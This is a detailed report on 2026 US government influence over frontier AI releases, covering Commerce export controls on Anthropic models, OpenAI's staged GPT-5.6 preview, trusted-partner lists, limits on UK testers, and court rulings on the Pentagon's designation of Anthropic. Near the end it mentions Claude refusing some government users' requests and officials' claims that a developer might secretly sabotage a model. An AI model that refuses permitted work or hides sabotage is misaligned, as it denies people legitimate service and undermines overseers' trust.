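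Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a third letter, on 30 June. Frenkel and Swanson report that he said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reconsider if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane, which had an interest in the matter because its lawyers represented Legion, quotes a passage in which the department expressly reserves the option to impose a new licence requirement. The firm points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

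Anthropic announced four undertakings of its own the same day, and they are more specific:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
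- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The company says this list combines work it was already doing with new proposals. It doesn't say which items, if any, Commerce had demanded in return for lifting the controls. The commitments in the letter are so general that officials could probably treat a disagreement over a future launch as a breach.

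Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July, but access to Mythos 5 resumed more slowly for its earlier users. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and foreign partners. The licence requirement no longer applied by then, so no known order required the company to wait for officials before giving those partners access.

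### "Analyze and approve"

Lutnick announced on X that the controls were being lifted. According to CNA, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds like licensing, which the early-access section of Executive Order 14409 disclaims.

Lutnick's "approve" may have been just shorthand for deciding that the model no longer needed an export licence. He was acting under the 2018 act, which is separate from the law behind the voluntary framework and gave him no general power to certify Fable 5 as safe. Americans had never needed his permission to use the model.

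In practice, though, Americans could not use Fable 5 until he lifted the order. During the negotiations, Anthropic also changed the product and made promises about future models, as a company might when seeking a regulator's consent. "Approve" is therefore fairly accurate, even if no statute provides for such an approval. The decision concerned only one developer, since the order set no standard that another company could read and meet.

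Kessler's testimony suggests that officials also saw the order as a way to pressure other developers. A congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. Even a developer that thinks the legal case for another export order is weak might comply, because it could lose weeks of sales before a judge considered the order.

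On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law. By the end of June, it instead had an informal arrangement with one department, which could reconsider the arrangement if circumstances changed. Relations did improve. In September, Axios asked the commerce secretary whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, and he said he trusted the company because "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

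## Government requests and the selection of customers

A developer can legally refuse a request, so a request works only if the developer fears the consequences of refusing. The Fable 5 shutdown, which officials say followed such a refusal, gave other American developers reason to worry that the same could happen to them.

### What a refusal might cost

Suppose an official asks Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, to delay the model's public launch. Each week of delay costs Larkfield $10 million. If Larkfield refuses and the government retaliates, perhaps by cancelling contracts or restricting Heron by order, Larkfield loses $400 million. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that Larkfield cares only about money.

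Larkfield does better to comply if the delay costs less than the probability of retaliation multiplied by the resulting loss. A three-week delay costs $30 million and retaliation would cost $400 million, so Larkfield should comply if it thinks the chance of retaliation is higher than 7.5%.

| Delay requested | Cost of the delay | Larkfield complies if the chance of retaliation is above |
|---|---|---|
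| 1 week | $10 million | 2.5% |
| 3 weeks | $30 million | 7.5% |
| 12 weeks | $120 million | 30% |

An order against one company can give officials more power over all the others, even if they make no threats. Before the June order, Larkfield might have put the chance of retaliation at 2%. Its expected loss from refusing would have been $8 million, so it would have refused even a one-week delay. If the order raised its estimate to 20%, the expected loss is $80 million and Larkfield will accept any delay shorter than eight weeks.

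But complying helps only if it makes retaliation less likely, so a government that punishes cooperative companies gives them less reason to comply. If Larkfield sees a 15% chance of punishment even when it cooperates, complying lowers the risk by only five percentage points. That reduction is worth $20 million, less than the cost of a three-week delay. Anthropic's experience gives some grounds for such pessimism. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic had worked with the government to find flaws in Fable 5 before launch, and that officials had not objected to the planned release.

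The comparison leaves out a good deal. A small developer might not survive a loss that a large one could absorb, and a delay costs more if a competitor launches in the meantime. Larkfield could sue, since the Constitution sets some limits on informal pressure, but winning months later would recover only part of the loss. Larkfield might also agree with the official that the launch should wait.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

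The first known request of this kind concerned Mythos Preview. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to the model any further, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* summarises. Officials apparently worried that the wrong people would get to use the model's hacking skills, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second worry was about the government's own supply, not safety. Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access on 2 June, but it is unclear whether officials had withdrawn their objection by then.

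Before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials since before the Fable 5 shutdown.

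Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about the plan on Wednesday 24 June and spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the same day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier, so Altman had reason to take the call seriously even if Lutnick made no threat.

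The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC (2026) that the testers reported problems, and that OpenAI either fixed them or argued that the behaviour was desirable. He said the company had made "many changes" but didn't describe any. OpenAI had planned to keep testing during this period anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the government's work added.

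On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch of GPT-5.6. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). Late that night OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on Thursday, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the company began expanding the preview worldwide in the meantime.

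A White House official disputed the words "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in a statement quoted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct as a description of the law, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept a finished product from nearly all its customers until the government's tests were over. The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

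### OpenAI's public statement and the leaked memo

OpenAI's public account of the preview gives officials a smaller role than Altman's memo to his staff does. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, says that the company was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that their "participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, this means that OpenAI chose the partners and told officials who they were. Altman wrote in the memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", though outsiders know the memo only through The Information's quotations. The Next Web (2026) attributes the same claim to Bloomberg.

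Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had approved the first users, and that OpenAI described the process to Fortune as sharing names and getting feedback. In theory, a company can keep a customer despite negative feedback, but OpenAI probably would not have tried because Lutnick was asking for more sign-offs.

The memo is probably a better guide than the announcement to how the preview worked. Altman was telling employees what to expect, while the announcement also had to be acceptable to the officials it described. But there seem to be no reports of officials rejecting a particular company, so they may have had a veto over customers without using it.

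OpenAI disliked the arrangement and said so in both the announcement and the memo. In the announcement, it objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", saying that it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. In the memo, Altman told his staff it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said it was complying because this was the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. This is much like Larkfield's reasoning that a short delay is worth accepting to avoid the risk of a longer one.

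OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release. Tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and GPT-5.6 was a large step up in ability. The company might therefore have staged the launch to some extent without being asked, though officials presumably wouldn't have reviewed the customers' names.

### The trusted-partner list

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited unnamed sources who said that the White House would also decide which companies could join early-access programmes for future models. One source linked this power to Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. The claim that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner also came from a single source. CNBC concluded that the future of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak was in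 doubt.

The White House replied, as it had to Axios ten days earlier, that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That position still allows officials to object to names on a partner list, which Executive Order 14409 more or less encourages them to do.

The claim also became firmer as other outlets repeated it. CNBC had reported one person's prediction about future rollouts, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, states that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require government approval". In the White House's public description of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse has no power over customer selection.

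Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos 5.1 is better evidence that the government kept some influence. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model. Although no known order covered it, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

By September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, a place on the government's list of trusted partners was perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, because it brings access to the most advanced models before their public release.

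Some of the confusion may come from the term, which had at least three meanings by then. Lutnick used it for the institutions that could have Mythos 5 back in June. OpenAI used it for its 20 or so preview customers. In the executive order, it means organisations that get a covered model after the government but before everyone else. Nobody has said publicly whether officials merged these groups into one list, or whether a company that qualifies for one developer's model also qualifies for another's.

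Selection can matter considerably to a company. Suppose two banks compete for the same customers, and only one gets Heron two months early to look for flaws in its own software. The other doesn't know whether officials rejected it, never considered it or expected it to apply. If Larkfield had made the choice, the excluded bank could at least complain to Larkfield or buy from one of Larkfield's competitors. In October, the government refused to give Protect Democracy records that included the partners' names.

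### American testing before British testing

Government testers can also be left off such a list. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from ONCD, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request.

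The senior official defended the request in comments to Politico. The White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House gave Reuters no immediate comment on the record.

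A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's public statement said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could deal with these risks alone, but it did not address the report. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

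Anthropic had not given UK AISI Mythos 5.1, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. He added that UK AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic obeyed the request and OpenAI did not. OpenAI could have complied by letting US agencies test Astra before the British did. Anthropic's stated reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 was that the model was available only to American organisations. That restriction may have resulted from the request or from a separate arrangement with officials. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that Anthropic "declined" to submit a model for the second time in a month, but that word may overstate how far the decision was the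 company's own.

The security argument for the request is reasonable. A foreign government with early access to a strong hacking model could find flaws in American networks before the Americans do, and even a close ally spies. Executive Order 14409 already gives the US government access first. But UK AISI has tested unreleased models for years, and if the American review lasts until a few days before release, the British get too little time to find much. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* (in Greek) relays Politico's view that the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and annoying the White House.

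The administration seems to have changed its mind within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, reports that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The administration doesn't appear to have published either the request or its withdrawal, so it could informally make the same request again.

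### The debate over de facto licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued when Trump signed the executive order that its voluntary scheme was really a licensing regime. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is that nobody knows what a developer must do to get a licence. He thinks even the administration doesn't know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

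Others reached similar conclusions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". The free-speech group FIRE worries about a few people controlling an expressive technology without democratic accountability (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz hopes that officials will at least replace case-by-case decisions with formal, predictable procedures, and regrets that for years nobody prepared any.

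The text of the executive order supports the opposite view. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued on 4 June that the order's disclaimer "slams the door" on an agency that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. But it also said the order's benchmark would be a good foundation for a mandatory system. The commentary appeared three weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, so it interprets what the order authorises but can't show how officials used their influence afterwards.

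"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the GPT-5.6 preview, because OpenAI waited even though it said it would have preferred not to and no law required it to. The term fits the American industry as a whole less well. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) notes that Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week, and mentions no hold on either. If there is a licensing system, it seems to cover only the few models that officials consider as dangerous as Mythos. It is also worse for developers than an ordinary licence in one respect, since a licence specifies what its holder may do, while OpenAI got no document that would stop officials from changing their minds.

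A source familiar with the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that the government had intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On one test of exploit-writing, the model was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it did not build a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI rated it below the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk.

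Thirteen days is too short for defenders to patch much, so the security case for the preview depends mostly on whether it improved the safeguards. If Altman's "many changes" included serious ones, the delay may well have been worth it. Transformer argues more broadly for government involvement because private companies should not decide alone how to deploy abilities that matter to national security. It still calls the White House's approach to Mythos "extremely sub-optimal", because officials had no specific authority to block the model.

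David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that restrictions would help China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks wrote that Trump had declared a year earlier that America would win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Two weeks before the post, Sacks had sided with officials against Anthropic over Fable 5. Trump shared some of Sacks's concern about China. In May he had put off signing the executive order because he thought it might hurt American companies competing with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. When the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Sacks called it "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules.

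A single delay of 13 days is short compared with the American lead. UK AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so the GPT-5.6 preview used up roughly 6% to 11% of that time. Sacks's case is stronger for repeated delays of unknown length, which make it hard for customers to plan around an American model. The State Department answered such worries by saying that dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide how long to delay a particular model.

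Altman accepts part of the administration's position. He told CNBC that government testing is good as long as the process is "understandable, fair, quick", and that the public will accept powerful models only if companies can back up their safety claims. He did not discuss the government's selection of customers in that interview, but OpenAI's announcement and his memo show that he didn't want it to be permanent. He also hoped that regulation would not hinder smaller companies. OpenAI could send experts to Washington for the duration of the tests, but a developer with thirty employees probably could not.

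Ball proposes that the government stop clearing individual models. According to SmarterX, he wants government-certified auditors to check each developer against its own published safety framework. A developer that passed its audit would not have to wait for officials each time it finished a model, and the government would have no reason to see its customer list.

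## What keeps the US government out of release decisions

No federal statute lets an American official approve or reject an AI model before its release. Officials have influenced releases anyway, by using powers that Congress granted for other purposes or by asking. Law, contracts and the organisation of the government limit what they can do, but a limit binds them only if someone outside the executive branch can enforce it. The best evidence of what courts will enforce comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, in which two courts reached opposite results within a month.

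### The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409

In the Federal Register text, the order's licensing disclaimer applies only to section 3 and leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. A law-firm commentary, Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, overstates this by calling it a "ban on mandatory AI preclearance", although it also warns that a president can easily repeal the disclaimer.

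A more strongly worded clause couldn't remove those powers either, because Congress grants them and only Congress can take them away. A president can tell a cabinet secretary not to use a power, and the secretary will normally obey, but only the president can enforce that instruction and can withdraw it the next day.

Section 5(c), a standard clause in modern executive orders, denies developers any enforceable right under the order. If officials kept Heron for 60 days instead of 30, Larkfield couldn't sue them for breaking the order, but it would keep its rights under the Constitution, a statute or a contract. Courts rarely issue orders against a president, but a developer can instead sue the agencies that carry out a president's instruction, as Anthropic did in 2026.

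The lack of a licensing statute is a bigger obstacle for officials than the disclaimer. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order invokes no statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a plausible statutory basis. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A general licensing scheme for AI models imposed without a statute would probably fail for the same reason.

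To stop a single model, an official needs only an existing statute that arguably applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, accordingly treats the June suspension of Anthropic's models as a separate approach from the order's voluntary scheme. It suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

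### Court review of export controls

People who sue over a federal agency's decision usually do so under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The APA requires agencies to consult the public before they issue most rules. It also lets courts set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency overlooked something important or gave a reason that its own evidence contradicts.

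Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act in June. The act exempts export controls from the consultation requirement and the APA's chapter on judicial review. Suppose the Commerce Department stops exports of Heron because an official has confused it with a more dangerous model. Larkfield would have an excellent case under the APA, but under the export statute it can't ask a judge to set the decision aside merely because the reasoning was bad.

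Challengers can still go to court in other ways, but these are harder. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts generally assume that Congress did not intend to bar constitutional claims unless it clearly said so. Courts will also hear a claim that officials acted entirely outside their statutory powers, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. The challenger has to show that officials violated a specific prohibition, not just that they misread their statute.

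This matters for the June order because the best objection to it was that using a model remotely isn't an export. A court deciding afresh what the regulations mean might well accept that argument, but a court that asks only whether the department went wildly beyond its powers might not.

Larkfield could also ignore the order and defend itself later. The act requires a hearing before the department can impose a fine, and a defendant in a criminal trial could argue that the licence requirement never applied, but few executives would risk prison to test that argument. The regulations also let companies appeal many decisions of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. In June the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who later defended the order before Congress.

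In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the court upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export law, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers. The case is usually cited for the view that courts keep some role. The extent of that role for AI models is unknown, because Legion LegalTech dropped its challenge to the June order before a judge could rule.

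### The free-speech argument

Since constitutional claims survive the export exemption, developers' lawyers have a strong incentive to make one under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The full argument against a restriction on releasing a model has four premises:

1. Releasing the model, or receiving its answers, is speech.
2. The government restricts it because of what it communicates.
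3. The restriction applies in advance, which makes it a prior restraint.
4. The danger isn't serious or certain enough to justify such a restraint.

No court appears to have ruled on this argument for a frontier model. The first premise depends on what the developer releases.

| What the developer releases | Best argument that it is speech | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas | Access to a frontier model doesn't usually include its code |
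| Weights | Researchers publish, study and modify them | Nobody can read them as text, and their main use is to run a machine |
| Answers | The developer shaped them in training, and users have a right to receive information | The developer has never seen most of them |

Source code has the strongest precedents for First Amendment protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges sided with him. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for some applications, and didn't let applicants ask a court to review a refusal.

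The *Bernstein* opinion, often cited for the claim that "code is speech", is much narrower than that and is not binding anywhere. The judges said they were not deciding that all software is expressive, and they left open the status of object code, the form that a computer runs. A few months later the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the case ended without another ruling on the main question. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from another appeals court, is firmer authority that source code has First Amendment protection, but it doesn't cover weights either.

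Weights look more like object code than source code, since weights and object code both consist of numbers that a person can't read directly. A researcher who publishes a small model's weights with a paper about how it works has a fair claim to be communicating with other researchers. Larkfield's claim is weaker if it keeps Heron's weights on its own servers and sells access, because it hasn't communicated the weights to anyone.

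Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right helps American users of a restricted model, but probably not foreigners abroad, who have no First Amendment rights according to *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020). Those are the people an export order restricts, so a developer challenging one would have to rely on its own rights or those of users in the United States.

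The second premise can be challenged even if the first is true. Courts are much more lenient towards a rule aimed at what a program does than towards one aimed at what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the code did. The government would presumably make the same argument about a model that breaks into networks. A developer could reply that such a rule still must not burden much more speech than necessary, and that an order blocking every answer to every foreign user fails that test.

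Prior restraint means forbidding a communication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it unconstitutional. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that licensed films, allows advance review only if the censor decides quickly, takes the matter to court itself and carries the burden of proof. Lutnick's letter of 12 June had no end date and no provision for going to court, so it would fail easily if the rule applied. Whether the rule applies depends on the first two premises, since a licence requirement for exporting a jet engine, for example, is not considered a prior restraint.

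The remaining argument for blocking a release is that the model is dangerous. In the Pentagon Papers case (*New York Times v. United States*, 1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't justified stopping them. The government would have a much stronger case for suppressing working attack code for an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, but it would need evidence about the particular model. If Anthropic was right that eight models could reproduce the exploit that led to the June order, blocking one of them would have prevented little.

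On balance, the argument would protect a researcher who publishes weights more than a company that rents out a model. That is awkward for security officials, because nobody can take back weights once they are published.

### When a request becomes coercion

When the government asks a developer to delay a model, it issues no order that the developer could challenge. But the Supreme Court has long recognised that officials can suppress speech without an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to ban books or punish sellers, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and the publishers sued.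 The Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, because people don't lightly ignore an official's veiled threats.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this would be illegal coercion if true. They confirmed that officials may criticise and try to persuade, but may not threaten adverse action to punish or suppress speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener and mentioned consequences, and whether the listener felt threatened.

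Suppose an official phones Larkfield and says, "We need three weeks to patch hospital systems before Heron goes on sale. It's your decision." This is persuasion, even if Larkfield finds the call uncomfortable. If the official adds that Larkfield's other export licences are due for review, the call looks like coercion.

The known facts about GPT-5.6 fall between these two calls. Lutnick had just used his power against Anthropic when, by one account, he warned OpenAI to wait. Nobody has reported that he mentioned any consequences. In that context, a court could interpret the warning as a threat, but it might also conclude that he wanted the tests finished.

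OpenAI would also have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech, and whether a model is speech remains unsettled. If it isn't, *Vullo* doesn't stop an official from pressing a company to delay its release. Under the decision, pressure on a company's business dealings can raise a speech issue, but Lloyd's business mattered in that case because Vullo was allegedly using it to silence the NRA.

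Anyone other than the developer would find it especially difficult to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their case 6–3 because they lacked standing, the right to bring it. They hadn't shown that a particular official caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, since the platforms had their own reasons for moderating. They also hadn't shown that it was likely to happen again.

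A software company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would run into both problems. It couldn't easily prove that the government's request caused its wait, because OpenAI had its own reasons for a phased release. The wait also ended after 13 days, which left nothing for a judge to stop. To challenge a future request, the company would have to predict which model officials would ask a developer to delay.

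OpenAI itself would have had standing to sue, but little to gain. The Supreme Court has refused to let people claim damages from federal officials for retaliation against speech (*Egbert v. Boule*, 2022), so OpenAI couldn't have recovered its lost sales that way. Its best outcome would have been an injunction against officials whose goodwill it needs for the next launch. Developers usually prefer not to enforce the rule against coercion, although they have the right to, and customers who might want to enforce it can't.

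### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic did sue, but in a dispute over military use of its Claude models rather than a release. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all limits on that use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

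On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two suits. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of a hearing in the California suit, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

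Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled in full in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) finds that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The protected speech was Anthropic's argument, made in public and to officials, about how the military should use AI, so Lin didn't need to decide whether Claude or its answers are speech.

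The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The four-page memo behind the designation included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so accepting the contract wouldn't have removed the supposed risk.

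Officials also didn't act as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Weeks later, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos. At a hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

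Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation. The memo warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic couldn't do this, because a model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change and the company has no access to it. A short exchange in March might have cleared up the mistake. The government dropped the claim during the litigation and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage.

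Finally, Lin found violations of the APA. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic wasn't one. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, because its brief had mentioned a few statutes only in passing, which wasn't enough to show that he had clearly exceeded his powers. *Youngstown* objections can therefore fail, at least when the president is directing the government's own purchases.

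In the Washington case, the federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) refused in April to suspend the second designation of Anthropic, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

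The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. He read the statute as being about what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive.

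| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt enough, with a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the first designation and the wider bans | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work stands |

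The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, since the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The measures they reviewed differed too. Wanting software that follows instructions can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not a ban at the housing-finance agency or a rule barring a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. Lin therefore had much stronger evidence of punishment in the measures she reviewed.

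The majority's factual case was not especially strong. It relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved those problems. One of them, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had foreign sabotage in mind, not an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

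The Pentagon's supporters think Lin ruled wrongly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that national security can't end judicial review, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's order leaves it free to do, but it isn't much of a reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

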